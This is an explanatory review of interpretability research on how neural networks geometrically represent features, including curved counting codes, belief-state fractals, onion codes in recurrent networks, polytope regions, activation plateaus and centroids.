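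The model can compare the count with the line width only because the curves bend. An attention head compares two vectors by applying a linear map and taking a dot product. If the count i and the width k were each stored along a line, the result would be proportional to i × k, which is largest when both numbers are large. If they lie on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when i and k match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the dot product peaks just before the line is full. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

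Bending also lets the vectors stay short. To keep 150 values distinguishable along a straight line, the network would need very long vectors for the high counts, and the rescaling steps in a transformer would shrink them again.

The geometry is simpler in the late layers. There the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, along curves that bend only moderately, so a single flat boundary can separate "fits" from "doesn't fit". On real text, this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same task thus uses a strongly curved code early in the model and a nearly linear decision near the end, which is another reason to specify the layer in every claim about geometry.

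Attempts to find the same geometry elsewhere have had mixed results. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the curve replicates for bracket depth and table column, with more than 90 percent of the variance in the first principal component. With that much variance along one direction, the curve seems closer to a slightly bent line than to a six-dimensional helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that, in a different model, an idealised helix had an R² of only 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300, and deleting the helix's dimensions did little harm until the lines grew long. Neither result contradicts the interventions on Haiku, but "helix" is probably too neat a name for what models generally learn.

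### Shapes predicted in advance

Gurnee and colleagues found their curve by exploring the data. Engels and colleagues found their circles the same way, plotting whichever components showed them most clearly (usually the second and third). Exploring is legitimate, but a cloud of points in thousands of dimensions has so many two-dimensional projections that someone who looks through enough of them will eventually find a tidy shape. A prediction made beforehand removes most of the freedom to choose among projections if it fixes the shape, the number of dimensions and the place of each input, because few accidental patterns would match all three.

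Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, made a prediction of this kind. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which are simple programs with a few internal states. At each step the program emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities, and the reader sees only the tokens. One of their examples repeats a cycle of three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. A reader who arrives partway through doesn't know which step comes next. The best such a reader can do is assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every token:

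new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T)

T is the table of probabilities of emitting the observed token while moving from one state to another. The list of probabilities is the belief state.

If the reader has seen only 0 then 1, the next token must be the random one. If the reader has seen only 1 then 0, the next step is equally likely to be "emit 0" or "emit 1". The next token has a 50 percent chance of being 0 in both cases, but the belief states differ. The token after next is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor should therefore distinguish the two cases, even though training scores it only on the next token.

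With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 text and found the fractal by fitting a linear map from its 64-dimensional final activations to the predicted beliefs.

A linear map with 64 input dimensions might be flexible enough to produce a fractal that isn't in the activations, so the researchers checked for this. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the same procedure sent every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80 percent. In a second process, where many beliefs share the same next-token probabilities, distances between activations tracked distances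 between beliefs (R² = 0.95) more closely than they tracked distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

The second result is less clear-cut than the first, because the geometry appeared only when the researchers pooled the activations of all layers. The theory doesn't specify a layer, so researchers have some freedom in choosing where to look. The theory also didn't predict everything in the Mess3 network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a markedly different fractal partway through such a network, between the attention and feed-forward steps, and explains it after the fact. A linear layout isn't inevitable either, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without one.

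Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) later compared two geometries in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 433, with nothing in the text to mark the five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a network needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination, but only 10, two per process, to track the processes separately. To capture 95 percent of the variance, the combined code should need 135 dimensions and the separate code 10. The trained transformer needed 11, arranged in five nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks with ample room for the combined code gave similar results.

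In a follow-up experiment, added noise made the five processes impossible to track separately without losing accuracy. The networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later expanded again when the noise was strong. So the tendency to represent the processes separately isn't just a response to the data, at least early in training.

These are tiny networks trained on artificial text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran the test on six open language models, which they prompted with 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the belief subspace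 with the correct belief, the language models predicted about as well as before, but when they substituted an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse. This is evidence that the language models use the belief states they form. However, the prompts were still strings of letters such as F, Q and V, not natural language.

Belief states are strong evidence that some features need several dimensions and that distances within them are meaningful. They are weaker evidence for curvature, because the triangle is flat. An even split between two states lies exactly halfway between their corners, as it would in a linear code. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) also points out that a probability for each value of a concept differs from the arrangement of those values. The belief-state theory predicts where "probably state A" lies relative to "certainly state A", but doesn't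 explain why the years should lie along a bent curve.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested for a curved shape known in advance rather than one found by searching through plots. They looked in open models of roughly 100 billion parameters for the positions of objects in the night sky, which form a sphere. In all but one model, they could place objects left out of the fit significantly better than chance. The median error in the better models was between 12 and 21 degrees, so the map is crude. They also checked that the sphere wasn't a by-product of a flat map correlated with it.

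### Probes that work only nearby

If a feature is curved, the direction that separates two neighbouring values should change along the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions matched the distribution, so it had in effect inferred the mean and the spread. Activations for different means formed one smooth curve, and activations for different spreads formed another, roughly perpendicular to it.

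To read the mean, the researchers trained a linear field probe, a family of linear probes with one for each value. They used nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes identified the mean correctly 87 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. Probes for neighbouring values pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could construct the probe for 350 by interpolating between its neighbours. Interpolation wouldn't normally work with probes for cats, dogs and horses, because nothing lies between those categories.

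A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 could also tell 350 from 400, but its accuracy fell for pairs further along the curve. So no single direction represents "a slightly higher mean" along the whole curve.

Poor transfer between local probes shows that the curve bends, but it doesn't rule out a probe that works for the whole range. On a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, the direction of travel is (0, 1) at the start and (−1, 0) at the end, so a probe trained at one end is nearly useless at the other. Yet projecting onto (−1, 1) puts every point in the right order. A single probe also reads the character-counting curve very well, despite its twists. A researcher who tests only local transfer or only a whole-range probe can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

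### What the linear account can accept

Much of this fits Olah's version of the linear account, which allows features with several dimensions as long as they add and scale. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, because each lies in a flat subspace. The largest component of their clusters was intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone, as Olah's definition requires. In his Anthropic note, Olah treats such a curve as a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the others.

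One result from Sarfati and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that features add. When the mean and the spread both vary, the activations form a surface, and adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread does not reproduce it, so if these are two features, they don't add. A defender of the additive view can reply that mean and spread together are one two-dimensional feature. That may be right, but as with the relabelled Othello discs, redefining a feature after a failed test needs independent support, such as a demonstration that the pair is irreducible.

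The dispute over the counting curve is partly about which description is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and a weighted sum of the two or three active ones closely reproduces the curve. They regard the two descriptions as dual. The features are easier to discover without knowing what to look for, whereas finding the curve requires a researcher to guess the underlying variable first. But the curve makes the computation much easier to follow, because "rotate and compare" replaces many separate interactions.

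Whether a curve is continuous is an empirical question, and Olah suggests testing it by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. By contrast, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that for temperatures and colours, a model's answers change smoothly as researchers move its activations along the curve. Both could be true, since there are many temperatures between warm and hot, but people rarely write about a day between Tuesday and Wednesday.

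Researchers have to show separately for each shape that the model uses it. Hanna and colleagues, whose work Engels and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U. They tested whether the U affected the model's output and found that it didn't.

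## The onion account: features stored by size

Olah's version of the linear account allows a circle or a helix in a flat subspace but rules out any code in which a vector's length determines what it represents. Elhage and colleagues accepted that non-linear codes were possible but suspected they are generally inefficient for neural networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found that small networks can learn a length-based code.

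### The repeat task

The network receives between one and nine tokens, each chosen at random from 30 symbols, and then a start signal. It must output the same tokens in the same order. After each output, it receives that token back as its next input.

The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A transformer can look back at every earlier position, but a recurrent network has only its state, a single list of numbers that it updates after each token. When the start signal arrives, the state has to contain the whole sequence. A GRU updates its state by

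new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · candidate

The candidate state depends on the newest token and the old state. The update gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each unit, and a unit whose gate is near 0 keeps its old value. Csordás and colleagues trained networks of 48 to 1,024 units on a million sequences. The smallest network repeated 95 percent of new sequences without error, and networks with 128 units or more repeated essentially all of them.

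The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. They looked for these subspaces with distributed alignment search, adding a step that learned how many dimensions to give each position. If the guess is right, replacing the values in position 3's subspace with those from another sequence should change only the third output. These swaps worked perfectly in networks with 1,024 units and never in networks with 64.

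Their next guess was that the network keeps a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own outputs, because after producing "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d" and output the other half. This explained the networks with 256 or more units and about half the swaps at 128 units, but it failed at 48 and 64.

In the largest networks, different units closed their update gates sharply at different times, which froze a separate group of units for each position. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The small networks may therefore store each token as a vector whose direction depends on the token and whose size depends on the token's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the tokens form layers of decreasing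 size.

To test it, they learned a vector x for each symbol and a rule for the scale s at each position j. To replace one token with another, they computed

new state = old state + s · (x_new − x_old)

s = g·γʲ + β·j + b

The exponential term matters most. If γ is 0.4, for example, that term shrinks to 40 percent of its previous size with each position. The network's weights stayed fixed, and an edit counted as a success only if the network then output the whole altered sequence correctly. The table gives the percentage of successful edits under each hypothesis.

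| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The per-position test is the hardest of the three because it changes about half the tokens at once, while the others change only one. But this difficulty hardly explains a score of zero, and the pair test also fails on the same small networks.

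### Why a linear probe can't read the code

Suppose there are only two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) |
| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
| bb | (0, 1.1) |

The decimal digits of the first number in each state give the sequence, with 1 for a and 0 for b: 1.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.0.

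All four states lie on one straight line, in the order of the table. A linear probe with a threshold can cut that line at only one point. A cut in the middle separates the states by first token, but no single cut can separate them by second token, which alternates a, b, a, b along the line. Swapping subspaces fails too, because the states differ along only one direction and that direction carries both tokens.

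The second token can be read once the first is removed. In (1, 0.1) the larger entry belongs to a, so the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second token is b. A GRU can do the same when it receives its own output back, because that output identifies the layer to subtract. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model that does this, with each layer 0.4 times the size of the one before, and all five trained copies repeated their test sequences perfectly. The ratio must be below one half so that all the later layers together stay smaller than the current one.

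In this example, the second token satisfies two of Park and colleagues' three notions of a linear concept. Adding (−0.1, 0.1) changes it from a to b whatever the first token is, so the differences between matching pairs are parallel and steering by adding a vector works. The third notion fails because a linear probe can't read the second token. Someone who found a vector that reliably edits that token could easily conclude, wrongly, that a linear probe would read it.

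A defender of the linear account might redescribe the features. Elhage and colleagues remark that non-linear codes can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features", and the exotic feature here would be the whole decimal number, which a linear probe reads easily. But the network has to output tokens, and the redescription doesn't explain how it gets from the number to its second digit.

### Checking the small networks

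When the researchers set γ and β to 1 instead of learning them, the onion edit at 64 units succeeded only 21 percent of the time, so its success depends on how the scale changes with position.

A more serious worry is that alignment search might not work on small networks. To check, the researchers trained GRUs that received blanks instead of their own tokens during the output phase, so they could not peel off layers. In the 64-unit versions of these networks, the search for pair subspaces succeeded 95 percent of the time, while the onion edit succeeded only 41 percent of the time.

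They also trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the state. These are the percentages for 64-unit networks:

| Probe | Network receives its own tokens | Network receives blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
| Small nonlinear network | 4 | 95 |
| GRU without its own tokens | 25 | 98 |
| GRU with its own tokens | 98 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |

The onion probe reads the largest layer, subtracts it and repeats. It works about equally well on both kinds of network, so its success is weak evidence of which code a network uses. The probes in the top three rows are more informative. They can read a 64-unit state when the network has learned without feedback, but they mostly fail on the ordinary networks. There, a nonlinear probe isn't enough if it has to read every position at once, and the only probes that succeed remove each token before reading the next.

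The same comparison complicates Csordás and colleagues' argument that the onion code arises because it saves room. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But the 64-unit networks that received blanks solved the task perfectly with a code that linear probes could mostly read, so 64 units are enough for such a code. Room does seem to matter at 48 units, where the networks without feedback struggled and those with feedback did not. A shortage of room may favour the onion code, but the network also needs feedback to decode it.

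### The edit also works on linear networks

At 1,024 units, the onion edit succeeds 94 percent of the time (bottom row of the first table), even though these networks keep each position in its own subspace.

Csordás and colleagues think this happens because all the networks start with their gates open and close them in order. Because the edit has separate values of g, γ, β and b for every unit, it can combine fast decay in some units with slow decay in others, which comes close to imitating gates that shut sharply one after another. The networks that received blanks fit this explanation. They can't use an onion code at any size, yet the onion edit's success rate on them rises from 41 percent at 64 units to 98 percent at 1,024. A successful onion edit is therefore weak evidence for an onion code unless the linear alternatives fail, as they do at 48 and 64 units.

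The edit's flexibility also weakens the conclusion about the small networks. If units decay at different rates, a token's vector changes direction as well as length. For example, a symbol with vector (1, 1) and scales of (1, 1) at the first position and (0.5, 0.1) at the second would point along the diagonal at the first position and nearly along the first axis at the second. A score of 87 percent is compatible with this change, so it doesn't establish that the direction stays fixed.

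Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, measured how much and in which direction each sound changed the state of another recurrent network, a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. The changes got smaller at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But the same sound also changed the state in different directions at different positions, and when two positions were far apart, the directions were almost perpendicular. They call this pattern a spiral.

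They then compared edits that should turn a real word into a made-up one. Spiral edits, which shrink and rotate the vector with position, succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the original onion edit and at most 17 percent for swaps of separate subspaces. When the target was a real word, spiral edits succeeded 93 percent of the time and onion edits 90 percent. Rotation helped most from the fourth position on, where the layers are so small that size barely distinguishes them. The spiral edit has fewer parameters than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain.

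If directions for distant positions are nearly perpendicular, the code is partway to giving each position its own subspace. The onion and linear codes may then be two ends of a range, with larger networks rotating the directions further. Momeni and colleagues propose testing this, but they studied only one trained network. They also analysed existing recordings from human auditory cortex and found that responses to the sounds in a word shrink with position, though this doesn't show that the brain uses response size to track order.

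### Looking for onion codes in larger models

These results refute the claim that every network represents all its features linearly, but it is less clear how far they apply to language models. An onion code suits a task that uses items in a fixed order, because reading the fifth item requires removing the first four. A transformer has less need for such a code, since attention can read the fifth position directly. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion code can't serve as general storage. They suspect that similar codes could still arise in large models, which have to fit a very large number of features into a fairly small residual stream, but they didn't test this.

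In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained language model. Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper, so he had reason to look for one. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't clearly overturn their statement, because it lies in a flat six-dimensional subspace that researchers can edit as a unit. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reports a stronger candidate, a non-linear feature that influences whether two chat models refuse a request, although the evidence depends on a flexible learned alignment map. This feature isn't a magnitude code. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues listed the onion code only for GRUs, and the non-linear codes they listed for language models were mostly circles and spirals.

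Transformers keep rescaling their activations, which is one reason to doubt that they use size. In most current models, each block normalises the copy of the residual stream it reads, while the stream itself keeps its length (*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, 2026). According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the next block's computation therefore depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), scrambling the direction of one component of the stream disrupted the model's behaviour far more than shrinking that component did.

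Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether activation length encodes truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained one set of probes on the raw activations, another on activations rescaled to length 1, and a third on the length alone. Rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. The length-only probes scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to guessing. Both results held even in Gemma-2-9B, where lengths varied by about 53 percent from prompt to prompt, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the Llama and Qwen models.

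This is good evidence that those concepts don't depend on the total length of an activation, but it isn't evidence against an onion code, which uses the relative sizes of the parts within an activation. In the two-symbol example, the states for aa and bb both have length 1.1, and those for ab and ba both have length 1.005. A length-only probe would therefore guess the second token at chance, even though this is a textbook onion code. Rescaling every state to length 1 doesn't destroy the code either, because the four states still point in different directions, at about 0, 6, 84 and 90 degrees.

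Normalisation might even help a transformer read components one at a time, from largest to smallest. If one block subtracted the largest component from the residual stream, the next block's normalisation would enlarge what was left. The onion probe of Csordás and colleagues works much like this. It normalises its input at each step but subtracts from the unnormalised state, and they found that normalisation greatly sped up its training. It is unknown whether any trained transformer does the same. Finding out would take a probe that removes one component before reading the next, which is a different experiment from comparing raw and rescaled activations.

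State-space models resemble the GRU more closely, because they also compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes a result by Wang and colleagues that in Mamba, a prominent state-space model, a token's influence decays exponentially with distance. That would make the newest token the largest layer, reversing the order found in the GRUs.

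Decay alone doesn't make an onion code, however, because the model would also have to use the sizes to determine each token's position. In Mamba, size would be an unreliable guide to position because, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, each new token controls how much of the old state survives, and some tokens nearly reset it. The size of an old token's trace thus depends on which tokens followed it as well as how many. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) instead explains the model's recall with a minimal circuit that stores each item with a key vector and retrieves it by taking the dot product of that key with a query. The items therefore differ in direction rather than size.

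## The polytope account: features as regions

In an onion code, the network uses a vector's size to record a token's position. But size can matter in any network with nonlinear functions, since a neuron that stays off for a short activation may switch on for a longer one that points the same way. The polytope account starts from this fact and divides activation space into regions according to which neurons an activation switches on. It treats a feature as a group of neighbouring regions.

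### Two neurons, four regions

ReLU, the simplest common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer reads an activation (a, b) with two ReLU neurons:

n₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

n₂ = max(0, a − b)

The first neuron is on when a + b is greater than 1, and the second is on when a is greater than b. The lines a + b = 1 and a = b therefore cut the plane into four regions.

| Neurons on | Code | Output (n₁, n₂) | Example |
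|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.5) gives (0, 0) |
| First only | 10 | (a + b − 1, 0) | (0.5, 1) gives (0.5, 0) |
| Second only | 01 | (0, a − b) | (0.4, 0.2) gives (0, 0.2) |
| Both | 11 | (a + b − 1, a − b) | (1.2, 0.6) gives (0.8, 0.6) |

Inside each region, the layer is a single affine map. In higher dimensions, the lines become flat walls, and the regions between them are polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons. Later layers add more walls, which bend where they cross earlier ones. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that a network of this kind is exactly equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one per polytope.

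In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call the third way of reading the table, the code, a spline code. It lists which neurons are on (1) and off (0) across a chosen run of layers, so it identifies both a region and the path that activations from that region take through the network. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. Codes 10 and 11 are at distance 1, and crossing the wall from 10 to 11 adds the second neuron's contribution and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. Black and colleagues therefore expect regions with similar codes to transform activations in similar ways, as long as no neuron has unusually large weights. A network can then treat two inputs similarly by mapping them to nearby regions.

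### Where a direction stops being valid

In the image model InceptionV1, lengthening a hidden activation can change what it represents. When Black and colleagues lengthened one produced by a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah. This shouldn't happen if features are directions and length is only intensity.

The two-neuron layer can do the same. It maps the activation (0.4, 0.2) to (0, 0.2), double that activation to (0.2, 0.4), and triple that activation to (0.8, 0.6). If the larger output determines the network's answer, tripling the activation changes the answer without changing the activation's direction.

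Superposition makes this harder to avoid. When feature directions overlap, the network relies on thresholds to filter out the interference. Suppose a neuron outputs zero when its total input is below 0.2, and an unrelated feature contributes 0.1. Tripling the activation raises that contribution to 0.3, so the neuron fires in response to the unrelated feature.

A defender of the linear account can reply that nobody expects a direction to keep its meaning at extreme magnitudes. Black and colleagues agree, but they object that the linear account leaves the limit undefined, and they propose that it lies at polytope boundaries.

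The argument applies only partly to transformers, because their blocks normalise their input. But lengthening one component, as a steering vector does, still changes its proportion in the input to each block.

### Three predictions

The first prediction was that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. Black and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, then did the same with spline codes in GPT-2. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning. One code cluster contained references to figures and tables, another contained decimal points, and another contained spans of time. It is a little surprising that codes work, since they keep only the sign of each number, but each code is also a list of inequalities that confines the activation to a small part of the space.

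This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Black and colleagues point out that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so any small enough region should have one meaning, and that clusters of raw activations also had one meaning each.

In the same experiment, Black and colleagues also extracted directions from the activations using non-negative matrix factorisation. They expected that these directions might change meaning from region to region, but found them largely consistent. Their main concession is therefore that some features are directions that keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, and they describe their account as a modification of the linear one.

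The second prediction was that walls are denser between things the network needs to tell apart. For pairs of images in InceptionV1, they measured

density = Hamming distance between the codes / distance between the activations

Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes lie further apart, and a longer path would cross more walls anyway. The density of walls was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small, though far too consistent to be chance, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network didn't show the difference, so training produces it. But a small difference in averages is not enough to locate a concept's edge by counting walls.

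The third prediction was that as an activation gets longer or shorter, the network's answer should change where the walls are dense, which would mark the limits of a direction's validity. This held only for shortening, where activations crossed a dense shell of walls roughly halfway to the origin. As activations got longer, they crossed fewer and fewer walls, yet the answer often changed anyway. Dense walls therefore mark only the inner limit. The shell also appeared for directions made of random noise, which suggests that it has little to do with the meaning of any particular direction.

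The two-neuron layer shows one way to miss the outer limit. As the activation is scaled up from (0.4, 0.2), it crosses its only wall at about 1.7 times its original length, but the neuron with the larger output switches at 2.5 times, well inside region 11. Black and colleagues expected scaling within a polytope to leave directions unaffected. That holds for a purely linear map, but an affine map also adds a constant, which matters less as the activation grows. The output can therefore change direction without the activation crossing a wall.

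### Too many regions, and no parts

Two neurons make at most four regions, and n neurons make at most 2ⁿ. Trained networks don't reach that maximum, but they use far more regions than anyone could inspect. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted them in a two-layer transformer with 256 ReLU neurons per layer and about 104,000 parameters, trained to check nested brackets. The 220,738 sampled activations fell in 67,313 different regions in the first layer and 145,834 in the second. The second layer averaged only about one and a half samples per region, so there must be many more regions that the sample missed.

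A program that McCann wrote by hand for the same task needs only 15 neurons, so a large number of regions doesn't imply that a network is doing something complicated. The neurons in McCann's network also have no bias terms, so all the walls of a layer pass through the origin, and lengthening the layer's input never moves it into another region. The argument from scaling therefore doesn't apply within such a layer, even though the regions are just as numerous.

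A more basic problem is that the polytope account doesn't divide representations into parts. Ten independent yes-or-no features need ten directions, and a researcher can study them one at a time. If the same features are described as clusters of regions, they need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, one for each combination, and the description doesn't show that half of those clusters share any given feature. Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes have not yet produced features that people can understand separately. They suggest looking for a dictionary of overlapping parts within the codes, and say they aren't sure that the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

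Most language models also lack exact polytopes. They use smooth functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, so a neuron has no sharp point at which it switches on. Theorists have extended the framework by replacing each 0 or 1 in the code with a probability and blending the affine maps accordingly, but this makes the boundaries between polytopes gradual. Attention complicates the account further because it multiplies activations from different positions together, and Black and colleagues left open how to define polytopes for it.

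### Activation plateaus

Later researchers kept the idea of regions but defined them by what the network does. An activation plateau is a region in which small changes to an activation barely change the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by moving in a straight line between the activations A and B of two prompts:

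new activation = A + α·(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1

They inserted each new activation after the first layer, at the last word, and measured how far the final activation moved. For the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word, the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily.

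Plateaus aren't single polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path between two prompts typically crossed one plateau boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neuron gates in the last layer changed sign. The definitions also differ. Activations in the same polytope go through the same affine map, which can still give them very different outputs, while activations on the same plateau must produce nearly the same output. In the two-neuron layer, only region 00 is a plateau.

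In untrained networks the output changed steadily along the whole path, and the jumps got sharper with more training and in larger models, so networks learn plateaus. It is less clear that plateaus correspond to meaning, as Janiak and colleagues propose. Among randomly chosen pairs of prompts, those with the steadiest change consistently had the same final token in both prompts, however unrelated the rest was. After only one layer, the activation may still mostly represent that token. A network without plateaus would also produce a steady change, so such a change doesn't show that "mist" and "dust" share a plateau.

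Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the source of the effect in GPT-2 Large. Plateaus sharpened gradually with each layer between the edit and the measurement. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without normalisation.

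Shinkle and Heimersheim also linked the plateaus to polytopes. They treated each GELU neuron as on when its output was positive and counted how many neurons switched at each step along the path. The count divided by step size rose at the plateau boundary in nearly every layer and stayed flat for a pair of prompts without plateaus. Polytope walls therefore seem to cluster where the output changes fast, as the second prediction suggests, but this evidence comes from a few example prompts.

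### What plateaus say about directions

There is a reason to expect plateaus if features are directions in superposition, even though one might expect a push along a feature's direction to have a proportional effect. The network would need to suppress the small, scattered errors that come from interference and let real features through. Its plateaus should then be narrower along feature directions than along others.

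Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations along two directions at once and recording how far they had to go before the output changed substantially. They fitted the boundary with

(s₁ / t₁)ᵖ + (s₂ / t₂)ᵖ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the push along each direction at the boundary, and t₁ and t₂ are the sizes needed to reach the boundary along each direction alone. If the model responds only to the overall size of the push, scaled for how sensitive it is to each direction, p is 2 and the boundary is an ellipse. If it responds specially to the two directions, p is above 2, and a push that mixes them has to go beyond that ellipse to reach the boundary.

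Directions built from contrasting sentences, for concepts such as gender or wealth, gave a p of about 2.3 across six models. Random directions and principal components gave about 2. This is good evidence that plateaus have a preferred set of directions, but the effect is modest. With p at 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, a perturbation that mixes them evenly has to be only about 5 percent larger than one along either direction alone. The six models included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results.

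Plateaus also distinguish real activations from realistic imitations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of the path. Between two real activations, they found a barrier of rapid change, with a basin of little change on either side. Pairs of artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones usually shared a single basin. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 or more, where 0.5 is chance.

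Describing activations only by their averages and correlations would therefore miss this structure. The basins are also compatible with curved features. Finlayson and colleagues expect that activations of the same token in slightly different contexts may lie along a low-dimensional surface, which would put a manifold inside a region. Plateaus can help determine whether a set of values forms one continuous shape or several separate states, as Gupta and colleagues showed with the days of the week.

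### Describing a region by its centroid

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the affine maps but avoid listing the regions. They summarise each map by one vector, the centroid, which is the sum of the rows of the map's matrix. In the two-neuron layer, the first neuron contributes the row (1, 1) when it is on and the second contributes (1, −1). The centroids are

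| Code | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

The name comes from a geometric construction in which each region has a centre and a radius, though the centre can lie outside the region. Walker and colleagues propose that features are directions among centroids. On this view, two inputs share a feature when the network processes them similarly, wherever their activations lie. The method also works for smooth networks, because the Jacobian (the matrix of slopes at a point) can replace the affine map.

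Centroids had already helped researchers study how networks learn. *GrokAlign* (2025) introduced the alignment between centroids and training data as a simpler measure of when a network starts to generalise. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer develops this alignment when it learns modular addition.

In the best test of the hypothesis, Walker and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of clothing. They added ten colours to the pictures and varied how well colour predicted the type of clothing. A linear probe could read colour from activations even when colour was useless for the task, but could read it from centroids only to the extent that it was useful. Centroids thus leave out some of the unused information that makes ordinary probes hard to interpret.

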